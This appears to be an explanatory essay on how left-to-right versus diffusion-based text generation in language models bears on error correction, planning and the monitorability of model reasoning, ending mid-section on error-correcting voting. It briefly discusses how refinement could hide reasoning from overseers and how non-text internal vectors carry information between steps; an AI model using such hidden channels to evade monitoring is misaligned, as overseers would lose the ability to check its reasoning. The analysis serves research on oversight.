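# Whether generation order affects the honesty, self-correction and monitorability of language models

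## Writing text left to right and writing it by refinement

A language model writes by choosing tokens, which are words or parts of words, according to probabilities it has learned from a very large body of text. Most language models, including those behind nearly all chatbots, are autoregressive, meaning that they write from left to right, choose each token based on all the earlier ones, and never change a token afterwards. A smaller family works by refinement, drafting a whole passage and improving it over several steps. These models can settle the end of a sentence before the beginning, and some can replace words they have already written. The main ones are diffusion language models, which learn to write by restoring deliberately corrupted text.

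Companies build diffusion models mostly because they are fast, but the way a model writes may also affect how far people can trust the text. A left-to-right model cannot erase a mistake, so one mistake might lead to others later in the text. But a diffusion model can revise its draft repeatedly before anyone sees it, which might hide reasoning that a left-to-right model would have to write out.

Trust here covers four properties. Correctness means that a model's assertions match the facts. A hallucination is a failure of correctness in which the model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. Honesty means that a model's assertions match what it internally represents as true, so a model can be honest and wrong. Faithfulness is how closely a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before or alongside an answer, reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability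 is how well an observer can infer specified properties of the model's behaviour from its output, such as whether it cheated on a task.

### Left to right

Take a text x of L tokens, x_1 to x_L. An autoregressive model builds the probability of the whole text out of L factors:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability. It holds exactly for any distribution over texts, so in principle the left-to-right order doesn't limit which distributions a model can represent. In training, the network minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next (*Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems*, 2026). Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, credits much of the method's success to the fact that the true earlier tokens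 are all available during training, so a transformer (the network design behind modern language models) can be trained on every position of a text at once.

Writing is slower because the network has to run once for each token. It reads the prompt and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token, often after sharpening the probabilities with a setting called temperature. Lower temperatures favour likely tokens more strongly. The program appends the drawn token and runs the network again on the longer text.

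Each step in this loop takes the earlier tokens as given and never revises them in light of later ones. Tokens stay fixed because of the procedure rather than any gap in what the network has learned. Right after a mistake, the network may well give a high probability to "wait, that is wrong", but it can only add those words to the end.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) compares two models prompted to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, wrote −1, worked through the arithmetic to get −25, and added a correction at the end, leaving the −1 at the top. DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model made from Gemma 4, also had −1 as its leading answer on the first pass. It changed this to −15 on the second pass and finished on −25 after five, so the reader saw only the right answer. The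 developers chose this single prompt and switched off both models' reasoning modes. The example shows how refinement can correct an early answer, but not how often it helps.

### Masked diffusion

The simplest diffusion language models use a mask symbol to stand for a missing token. For each training text, the developers draw a number t between 0 and 1 and then, in the formulation of *LLaDA-V* (2025), mask each token independently with probability t. The network predicts the missing tokens from the remaining text on both sides of each gap. Because t varies, the same network learns to fill in text at every stage of writing, from almost entirely masked (t close to 1) to nearly complete (t close to 0).

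Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained the open model LLaDA in this way. Its loss, in the form that *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) gives, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_i^t \text{ is masked}]\;\log p(x_i \mid x^t)\right]$$

Here x^t is the damaged text, and the indicator **1** equals 1 at masked positions and 0 elsewhere, so only predictions of masked tokens count towards the loss. Dividing by t compensates for the number of masked positions, which is about nine in ten at t = 0.9 and one in ten at t = 0.1. The loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, which autoregressive models minimise directly. Both kinds of model are therefore trained to match the distribution of real text.

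To generate text, the program reverses the masking. It chooses a length and a number of denoising steps, and starts with only masks after the prompt. At each step, the network predicts every masked position. The program commits the predictions with the highest confidence, meaning that it keeps those tokens fixed as context for later steps, and leaves the rest masked. Confidence therefore determines the commit order, which need not match the order of the words in the text, though the orders researchers have measured are less unusual than this suggests.

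Suppose the prompt is "Where did the neighbours go?" and the answer has six positions. The program allows three steps, so it makes two commits per step. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Draft at the start of the step | Likeliest token at each open position | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ | They 0.95, moved 0.60, to 0.90, New 0.40, York 0.40, yesterday 0.30 | They, to |
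| 2 | They ▢ to ▢ ▢ ▢ | moved 0.85, New 0.50, York 0.50, yesterday 0.70 | moved, yesterday |
| 3 | They moved to ▢ ▢ yesterday | New 0.55, York 0.55 | New, York |

The third step went well partly by luck. Suppose the remaining 0.45 probability at each of the two open positions belongs to "San" and "Francisco" respectively. LLaDA's rule takes the most likely token at each position, which gives "New York". A sampler that drew the two tokens at random would write "New Francisco" or "San York" in almost half of all runs (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495), because the network's prediction for each position doesn't take into account the token drawn at the other. One more step avoids the problem, because the program commits "New" alone and "York" is then nearly certain on the next pass. Diffusion models get their speed from committing many tokens per step, but doing so can produce mismatches like these.

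The table also shows that "They" and "to", which were filled in at step 1, could not change at any later step, a limit that popular descriptions of diffusion tend to miss. LLaDA's algorithm gives every filled position a confidence of 1, so it is never among the least confident ones. Nie and colleagues call their rule "low-confidence remasking", which is confusing because it remasks only guesses that the program had not yet accepted. *MDPO* (2025) treats this permanence as a key limitation of the rule. Several later methods add remasking in the stricter sense, which returns a filled position to the mask symbol so that the model can predict it again. Without it, masked diffusion makes tokens as permanent as autoregressive writing does, but in a different order.

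### Other kinds of refinement

Pure masked diffusion requires the length of the text to be set in advance, and it reprocesses the whole text at every step. Block diffusion avoids both problems. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026), it is one of two extensions that production models rely on. The model refines one block of positions, often called the canvas, then freezes it and starts on the next block to the right. It caches its internal results for finished blocks, much as an autoregressive model does for the text so far. If the canvas is one token long, the model fills a single position given everything before it, which is exactly left-to-right generation. If the canvas is as long as the text, block diffusion is the same as the procedure in the table. Practical models use a canvas length between these two extremes.

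Developers can also corrupt text by replacing tokens with others drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, a method called uniform-noise diffusion. The corrupted text has no blanks, only wrong words among right ones, so the network has to determine at every position whether the current token belongs there. This makes training harder in one respect, but any token can change at any step because none is marked as finished.

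**Continuous diffusion.** Image generators add Gaussian noise, small random amounts, to the brightness of pixels. Developers can add the same kind of noise to a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens. Dieleman dates the first wave of these models to 2022. In 2023, one careful measurement found a continuous model 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive one. Interest collapsed after that year, and nearly all research moved to masks and random tokens. The approach returned in 2026. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Mardani, 2026) presented Sigma, with versions of 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that compete with masked diffusion on mathematics and code. *Towards Training Your Language Flow Model from Scratch* (Rombach, 2026) followed on 3 December with FLUNG 8B, which is closely related to diffusion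 models and was trained on about a trillion tokens. It matches open discrete diffusion models in quality, and in a controlled comparison at 1 billion parameters the method performed far better when writing many tokens at once. An overseer can't read a continuous model's half-finished drafts directly, because they are lists of numbers that must first be translated into words.

**Insertion and deletion.** All the methods above work on a fixed row of slots, so a finished row has no room for a word missing from the middle. Edit-based models can add a slot between two tokens or remove one, which lets the text grow and shrink during generation. dIESL, a working group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studies insertion and edit-based generation alongside masked diffusion.

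### DiffusionGemma

Much of the evidence on how refinement affects transparency comes from one model, DiffusionGemma, which Google released on 10 June 2026. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, advertised it as up to four times faster than usual. It is useful to researchers because anyone can download the weights and because it has an autoregressive twin, Gemma 4 26B. The DiffusionGemma Team started from the finished Gemma 4 26B, which has 25.2 billion parameters and uses about 3.8 billion of them for each token, and retrained it with less than a tenth of the tokens used to train the original.

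The retraining had two stages. In the first, the model learned to restore canvases of 256 tokens after the developers replaced a random share of the tokens with random ones. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded good answers and pushed the model to reach them in fewer steps. This stage raised the average output from 5 tokens per pass of the network to nearly 20. It also made the model's texts, including its written reasoning, nearly half as long, whereas reinforcement learning often makes the texts of autoregressive models longer.

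DiffusionGemma combines block diffusion with random-token noise. To write one canvas, it goes through the following steps.

1. The network reads the prompt once and stores the result. The canvas starts as 256 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 262,000.
2. The network looks at the whole canvas in both directions and outputs a probability distribution for every position. The sampler draws a candidate token at each.
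3. The sampler ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, which is zero when one token has all the probability. Starting from the lowest, it accepts candidates until their entropies add up to more than 0.1.
4. Every position that it did not accept gets a fresh random token.
5. The model repeats steps 2 to 4, at most 48 times in all. It stops early once its average entropy has fallen below 0.005 and its likeliest tokens are the same as on the pass before.

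The rule in step 3, entropy-bounded sampling, addresses the "San York" problem. Two positions that are each split 55 to 45 have an entropy of about 0.69 each, so accepting one reaches the sampler's limit and leaves the other for the next pass. If all the other positions are certain, they add no entropy and the sampler accepts them in the same pass. Harder text therefore takes more steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 to 16 is usual. Acceptance is provisional, because the next pass ranks all 256 positions again and can drop a token accepted earlier.

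In step 4, a position with two good candidates goes back to random noise, but DiffusionGemma keeps the information about those candidates through self-conditioning. After each pass, it computes an average of all token embeddings for every position, weighted by the probabilities it has just predicted, and gives these vectors to the next pass along with the draft. At the fourth position of the example, the vector would be roughly 0.55 of "New" plus 0.45 of "San", whatever random token the canvas held. Cuturi (2026), in *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, traced part of the benefit of self-conditioning in continuous models to its effect on training. It exposes the network to the kind of half-finished state it will meet when it writes, which is rare in ordinary training. The vectors are the awkward part of the design for oversight because they carry information from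 step to step in a form that is not text. Engels and colleagues tested whether people can still read them.

DiffusionGemma freezes each finished canvas, adds it to the stored context and begins the next with 256 new random tokens. It writes the canvases from left to right and can revise only the current one, so it can't correct a mistake in the first canvas after finishing it, just as Gemma 4 couldn't correct the −1 it had written.

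The same weights can still write one token at a time, which allows a three-way comparison between the original Gemma 4, the retrained model writing left to right, and the retrained model writing by refinement.

### Diffusion models in late 2026

Several diffusion models are now in use. *Beyond the Sequentiality Bottleneck* (2026) describes the original LLaDA as comparable to autoregressive models in performance. LLaDA has since grown to 100 billion parameters. The paper also mentions Dream, another open model. The developers of Dream and DiffusionGemma each started with the weights of an autoregressive model. NVIDIA has released Nemotron Diffusion. The best-known commercial models are Inception's Mercury series and Google's Gemini Diffusion.

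The DiffusionGemma Team compared several of these on the same tests. The figures below are scores out of 100 on competition mathematics (AIME 2026), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench v6), followed by average output speed.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, autoregressive | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 303 |
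| DiffusionGemma, writing left to right | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 204 |
| DiffusionGemma, writing by refinement | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash 100B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 375 |
| Nemotron Diffusion 14B | 40.0 | 47.0 | 28.6 | 49 |
| Mercury 2, high reasoning effort | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 |

The speeds are only roughly comparable, since LLaDA ran on eight newer chips, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma each ran on one older chip, and the team timed Mercury 2 over its public interface. Gemma 4 generates 303 tokens per second when it drafts a few tokens ahead and 204 when it doesn't. DiffusionGemma has a speed advantage when a machine serves one user or a few, but at around 32 simultaneous requests, autoregressive models begin to produce more text in total.

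The three Gemma rows are the most informative about quality. DiffusionGemma scores 19 points below Gemma 4 on AIME, but recovers 15 of them when it writes left to right with the same weights. On LiveCodeBench it recovers only 2 of 8. So at least in mathematics, much of the loss seems to come from writing by refinement rather than from retraining having damaged the model's knowledge. However, the model also writes about 30% more text on average in left-to-right mode, which may explain some of the gain, since longer reasoning usually helps. The table also doesn't show that diffusion is necessarily worse, since Mercury 2 beats Gemma 4 on two of the three tests, though Inception has not disclosed Mercury 2's size.

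Inception introduced Mercury 3 on 19 October 2026 in *Diffusion at Scale*. The model is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury and writes 1,068 tokens per second. It outscores GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 while running four to eight times faster, though these are OpenAI's and Anthropic's fast, cheap models, not their strongest. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, saw its main use in agents and coding tools, which call a model many times in a row.

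Engels and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that most frontier systems were autoregressive, and Dieleman said much the same of language models in general in August. Diffusion can also be used to speed up autoregressive models. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) adds a small set of diffusion weights to an ordinary autoregressive model, so that it can draw several tokens at once from its usual left-to-right distribution. The resulting model, Uno, runs up to three times faster than the base model with no loss of quality, and its 8-billion-parameter version beats both DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2 in tool use, coding and work on long texts. Because Uno's text follows the same distribution as the base model's, Uno belongs with the autoregressive models where errors and revision are concerned.

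## The order in which a model settles its words

The terms "autoregressive" and "diffusion" describe how a program fixes tokens, and they are a poor guide to the order in which a model makes its decisions. A left-to-right model doesn't necessarily make them from left to right, nor does a diffusion model necessarily make them all at once.

Generating a text involves three orders. Position is the order in which a reader reads the words. Commit order is the order in which the program fixes them. Decision order is the order in which the model settles what the text will contain, such as an answer's length or the word that will end a line. A decision counts as made once something inside the model causes the later text to come out a certain way, even if none of that text exists yet.

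In the six-token example above, the program committed "yesterday" before "New York", so the commit order differed from the order of the words in the text. In an autoregressive model the two orders always match, but the model can still choose a word before writing the ones that precede it. For example, after the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" before "accountant", even though the right article depends on the noun. If it writes "an" because "accountant" will follow, it has already chosen the noun.

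The positions are visible in the text, and a log of the program's steps records the commit order. Finding the decision order takes experiments on the model's drafts or its internal states.

### Measuring commit order

The usual measure is Kendall's tau-b, which compares two rankings of the same items. Take every pair of tokens in a text. A pair is concordant if the token that stands earlier was also the earlier commit, discordant if it was the later one, and tied if the program committed both in the same step. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs, T tied pairs and N pairs in total,

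$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{N\,(N - T)}}$$

(The general formula also allows for ties in position, but no two tokens share one.) Writing one token at a time scores 1 if it runs strictly left to right and −1 if it runs strictly right to left. A score near 0 means position and commit order are unrelated.

Suppose a diffusion model writes five tokens in three steps:

| Token | They | moved | to | Paris | yesterday |
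|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Commit step | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The five words form ten pairs. "Moved" and "to" are in reverse order, and so are "Paris" and "yesterday". "They" ties with "to", and "moved" ties with "yesterday". The other six pairs are concordant, so tau-b is (6 − 2) / √(10 × 8), or about 0.45.

Ties also lower the maximum score. Even if all eight untied pairs had been in text order, the score would have been 8 / √80, or about 0.89. In general, the maximum is the square root of the share of pairs that are not tied, so it can be well below 1 for a model that commits many tokens at once.

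### DiffusionGemma leans left to right

In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) measured the order in which DiffusionGemma commits tokens. They attached a recorder to the sampler to log the first pass on which it accepted a token at each position. They ran 20 prompts for each of six kinds of task, with five random seeds per prompt, which gave 600 texts.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* specifies random-token noise rather than masks, so they are mistaken in calling DiffusionGemma a masked diffusion model. The error doesn't affect the measurements, because the recorder logs whatever the sampler accepts. *One Block Ahead* (2026) points out that the remaining masks in a masked model show how far a block has got. DiffusionGemma's canvas has a token in every slot from the start, so a recorder is useful for tracking its progress.

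For comparison, Asaria and colleagues calculated the score of a hypothetical process that commits blocks of 16 tokens strictly from left to right, each block all at once. The last column below shows the approximate maximum score the ties allow, calculated from the share of tied pairs.

| Task | Tau-b | Tau-b of strict 16-token blocks | Tokens per pass | Tied pairs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
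| School mathematics | 0.51 | 0.96 | 25.5 | 28% | 0.85 |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 0.94 | 23.0 | 49% | 0.71 |
| Code from a description | 0.60 | 0.96 | 19.8 | 19% | 0.90 |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 0.41 | 5.8 | 50% | 0.71 |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 0.96 | 12.6 | 11% | 0.94 |
| JSON | −0.04 | 0.75 | 8.5 | 72% | 0.53 |

Asaria and colleagues conclude that the model has a partial left-to-right bias, with real disorder inside the blocks. That seems right for open-ended writing, where few pairs tie and the score is still far below its ceiling. For code completion the comparison with strict blocks exaggerates the disorder, since the ties alone would hold the score to about 0.71. The authors accept that much of the apparent disorder is order that their method can't resolve. Across the six tasks, only 9% to 21% of all pairs were in reverse order. (The block comparison is not much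 use for the factual answers, which are too short to fill many blocks.)

JSON, a rigid format for structured data, is the exception. Its score is close to zero, so a token's position is almost unrelated to when the model commits it. This makes sense because JSON's brackets and field names are predictable wherever they appear. In one JSON example from the DiffusionGemma Team, the whole canvas settled in two or three passes, which leaves little order to measure.

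Studies of this kind are easy to get wrong, and Asaria and colleagues list several traps, some of which they had fallen into themselves:

- The unused end of a canvas fills up with end-of-text tokens, which the model commits early. Counting them gives a tau-b of about −0.9, as if the model wrote backwards. The scores above leave them out.
- Grouping tokens into larger bins hides the disorder within each bin. On mathematics, the score climbs from 0.59 with bins of 4 tokens to 0.91 with bins of 64. An earlier run with two seeds had led the authors to think that 16-token blocks were special, but the score rises smoothly and nothing happens at 16.
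- The recorder logged only the first acceptance at each position, but the sampler later dropped accepted tokens 4,524 times, and only 220 of the 600 texts had no such reversal. The scores for those 220 are similar to the rest.
- Pooling tasks can reverse a result. On mathematics, a correct answer had been committed with more confidence than a wrong one in about 75% of comparisons, while on factual questions the figure was 47%, no better than chance. Pooled across tasks it was 44%, which looks as if confidence went with error, but only because the tasks differ in difficulty and in typical confidence.

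With 20 prompts per task and a single model, the exact figures deserve less weight than the general pattern.

### Why LLaDA and Dream differ

In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) compared the drafts of two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, on a question about the Teton Range and Jackson Hole. Each model had 1,024 positions and 1,024 steps. After 16 steps, LLaDA had written the start of a sentence, which broke off at "located in the of the". Dream had a similar opening, then a gap, then the word "Park". By step 64, LLaDA had extended its opening into several clauses, while Dream had placed "canyons" and "Tetons" further along with masks between them. Guo and Tan found that LLaDA mostly wrote from left to right, with reversals of only a token or two.

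They attribute this mainly to the rules for choosing which tokens to commit. LLaDA commits a fixed quota of its most confident predictions at each step, whereas Dream picks the position with the lowest entropy and has no fixed quota. The two rules often agree, but not always. For example, one position might have a candidate at 0.60, with the other 0.40 spread evenly over a thousand tokens, while another is split 55 to 45 between two tokens. LLaDA's rule picks the first position because its top candidate is more probable, while Dream's picks the second because its entropy is lower, at about 0.7 nats against 3.4.

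This explanation is plausible but untested, because Guo and Tan did not swap the rules between the models. They acknowledge that training data may play a part. The quota probably matters little in their example, because both models seem to have committed about one token per step. The difference in order is also relevant to how the two models hallucinate.

*Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* (Sun, Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument that choosing words by confidence should produce something close to left-to-right order. It starts from a prompt followed only by masks. The network can predict the first missing word directly from the prompt. To predict the tenth, it has to average over everything that might fill the nine gaps before it, which flattens the distribution.

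They put a bound on this. Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the probabilities of the likeliest and second-likeliest next word when all the earlier words are known, and let m_n be the highest probability at the nth open position. At best, the likeliest previous word gives a candidate probability ω₁, and every other previous word gives it at most ω₂. Therefore

$$m_n \le \omega_1 m_{n-1} + \omega_2 (1 - m_{n-1})$$

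With the values the team used in its comparison with LLaDA, the bound falls from about 0.70 at the first open position to 0.53 at the second and 0.44 at the third, and levels off near 0.32. The leftmost open position therefore usually has the highest confidence. Once the program fills it, the next position usually has the highest confidence, and so on.

In tests on four sets of 100 questions, LLaDA's confidence dropped steeply over about the first 15 positions. It rose again towards the end, where end-of-text tokens are easy to guess, and this sometimes makes the model fill in its text from the end backwards.

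The bound assumes that ω₁ and ω₂ are the same everywhere and that each choice of previous word leads to a different most likely next word. The paper calls both assumptions strong. The second fails for JSON, where a closing bracket may be certain whatever comes before it. Flattening also raises entropy, so the argument should apply to Dream as well, but Dream's "Park" shows that it describes only a tendency. It does explain why a method that permits any order so often ends up near the usual one.

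### Deciding the length and the algorithm first

The end-of-text tokens that distort tau-b also show the model's estimate of how long its answer will be. Engels and colleagues prompted DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After a single pass, the model gave nearly 100% probability to padding at every position beyond 55, although its predictions for most of the words were still uncertain. The finished answer was 50 tokens long.

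If p_i is the probability that position i holds padding, the expected length is the sum of (1 − p_i) over the canvas. The researchers varied the number of sentences they asked for and found that this estimate tracked the final length closely after one pass and almost perfectly two passes later. They tested variants of only one prompt, but the effect is strong. A commit-order score should leave out padding, but it then doesn't measure when the model settles the length.

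Code shows a similar pattern. When Engels and colleagues asked for a Python function to find the longest contiguous subarray in a list of integers, the model first settled the function's name and the markers around the code block, then the main loop, and then the tracking variables and comments that appear above parts of that loop. They saw this order in many coding prompts but give no count. It is compatible with the positive tau-b scores for code, because a model can settle text broadly from left to right and still settle a few important lines early. The score averages over all pairs of tokens, so it gives the line that determines the algorithm no more weight than a comment.

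### Left-to-right models can plan ahead

An autoregressive model can't write the main loop first, but it can settle a later word internally before writing the words that lead up to it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found a representation of "rabbit" already active at the line break, though they had guessed that the model wrote such lines word by word without much forethought. When they altered that representation, both the rhyme and the words before it changed.

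A word can be predictable from a model's internal state even if that state does nothing to produce it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore counts an internal representation of a later word as planning only if it causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits.

They tested both on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using the "accountant" prompt and similar prompts. The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct, while the smallest ones always wrote "a". When the researchers switched off the internal features representing the upcoming noun, the models became less likely to write "an" correctly. Strengthening the same features corrected many of the failures.

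Rhymes were harder for these models. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models adopt the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The models had settled on a sound early, but they did not adapt the rest of the second line to suit the new word.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran a similar test on three model families at more than ten sizes. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the swap produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of runs. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it did almost nothing, because those models kept attending to the rhyming word in the first line instead of using the rhyme information at the line break.

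Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering the rhyme at the line break also works in the much smaller Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. These models also don't always plan far ahead when they write. On general text, Ma and Rui's classifiers predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did. Still, planning increased with size within the Qwen-3 family. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than any of these and may plan further ahead.

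An overseer who knows that a model is autoregressive therefore knows its exact commit order but very little about when it made its decisions. Knowing that a model uses diffusion doesn't establish even the commit order, as LLaDA and Dream show. To find out when a model made a decision, an overseer needs evidence about that particular model and task. This evidence can come from the model's drafts if it produces any, and otherwise from interventions on its internal states. The timing matters most when the model decides on an answer to a question before writing its reasoning.

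## How early errors become fixed

Wrong decisions do the most damage when they come early, because the model builds on them. Error commitment occurs when a program makes a wrong token permanent and the model then treats it as a premise for everything it generates afterwards. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how all later tokens in an autoregressive model depend on the corrupted prefix, which pulls the model's predictions away from those it would have made after correct text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) calls this self-delusion, because the model treats its own earlier output as if it were part of the input.

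The best-known argument against left-to-right generation is only about how likely a model is to make a first error, not how much harm that error does.

### The compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was then also at Meta, was presenting this argument by March 2023. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, LeCun pictured all possible texts as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some probability e of leaving the correct tree, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

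$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

LeCun concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them. If a model gets one token in 1,000 wrong on average, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of being correct (0.999^1000), and a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1% chance.

The algebra is right, so everything depends on whether the premises describe real models. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three:

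1. The error rate e is the same at every position.
2. Errors at different positions are independent of one another.
3. The model never recovers from an error.

LeCun acknowledged in an interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that the second one is "a very strong assumption". But he presented the argument again in September 2025, as PPC Land's *LeCun Calls Auto Regressive LLMs Doomed at NYU Seminar* reported, and *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats the inability to roll back an early error as the main structural weakness of autoregressive generation.

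The table below keeps e at 0.001 and changes the other assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three premises hold | 37% | 0.005% | about 0 |
| Only one token in ten is critical | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| The model repairs nine errors in ten and never repairs the tenth | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| The number of critical tokens grows with the square root of the length | 90% | 73% | 37% |
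| The model has a 0.9% chance of repairing an error at every later token | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Having fewer critical tokens, or repairing most errors, helps a lot at 1,000 tokens but only delays the decline. The model can write ten times as much before its chance of success falls to 37%, and that chance keeps falling exponentially afterwards.

The last two rows change the shape of the curve. In the fourth, a text of 1,000 tokens has 100 critical ones, but a text of 10,000 has only 316. The fifth is a version of Miranda's alternative, in which a text can repeatedly go off track and recover. If r is the chance of recovery at each token, the probability of being on track levels off at r / (e + r), which here is 0.9. This row counts only whether the text is on track when it ends, so the text may still contain earlier mistakes. That measure is adequate for a question with one final answer, but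 not for a program in which every line has to run. Miranda proposed testing which curve fits real systems better, but reported no results.

### Replies to the argument

A model can recover from an error only if a text that makes a mistake and then corrects it counts as correct. In *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs Are Doomed*, a forum discussion from 2023, the writer Gwern argued that models already correct themselves this way when they reason in writing. A model can write down a wrong estimate, revise it and finish with the right answer, so the probability of error rises and then falls, whereas in LeCun's formula it can only rise.

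Another participant answered that a deeper problem remains. If a model's next-token probabilities differ slightly from those of human text, the likelihood that a human would have written anything similar to the model's output falls exponentially with its length. The model therefore ends up continuing texts unlike any in its training data. A third participant objected that a long text doesn't need to be probable as a whole, as long as each step follows sensibly from the ones before.

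The exchange ended with a prediction that errors should be more of a problem in areas where people don't publish their corrections, such as scientific papers. The internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, so a model can learn to continue correctly after one. On this view, the chance of recovery depends on the training data as well as generation order.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the first premise instead. They divide the n tokens into k key tokens, with a high error rate, and the rest, whose error rate approaches zero as context accumulates:

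$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

They estimate that 5% to 10% of tokens are key. One of the studies they rely on found that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend appreciably on distant context, and in another, altering a similar share of words changed models' decisions. They also suggest that k grows more slowly than n, because even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of decisions.

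The general idea is plausible, but the evidence for the numbers is indirect. A token can be critical without depending on distant context. For example, one wrong digit can ruin a calculation even if it depends only on the line above. The slow growth of k is a hypothesis, and it matters most. If key tokens were a fixed share of all tokens, the decline would still be exponential. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on a single benchmark.

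### Error rates over long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the premises by giving models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. The models had all the knowledge they needed and a complete plan, so any mistake was in carrying out the plan. Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

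The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they put down to the length of the text. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and the more wrong answers there were, the further it fell. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the effect of length, but not the effect of past errors. (Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, which has nothing to do with the diffusion technique of the same name.)

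So error rates are neither constant nor independent, and in this test both departures from the premises hurt the models. A rising error rate in long texts lowers the chance of a flawless run. Errors that cause more errors matter only when a task tolerates a few mistakes or leaves room to fix them, because otherwise the run has already failed at the first error.

When the Qwen3 models reasoned in writing before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and deleting the record of them also helped models that didn't reason. The reasoning models therefore seem to have ignored the errors rather than corrected them.

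Written reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of numbers each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six numbers, while with written reasoning Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If the compounding formula holds, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, and the strongest models now are more capable. By the same formula, a small improvement in accuracy per step, from 99% to 99.9%, raises the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without error from 69 to 693.

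Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got much further by building error correction into the system around the model. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, giving it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling until one answer had come up three more times than any other.

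If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins by k votes with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

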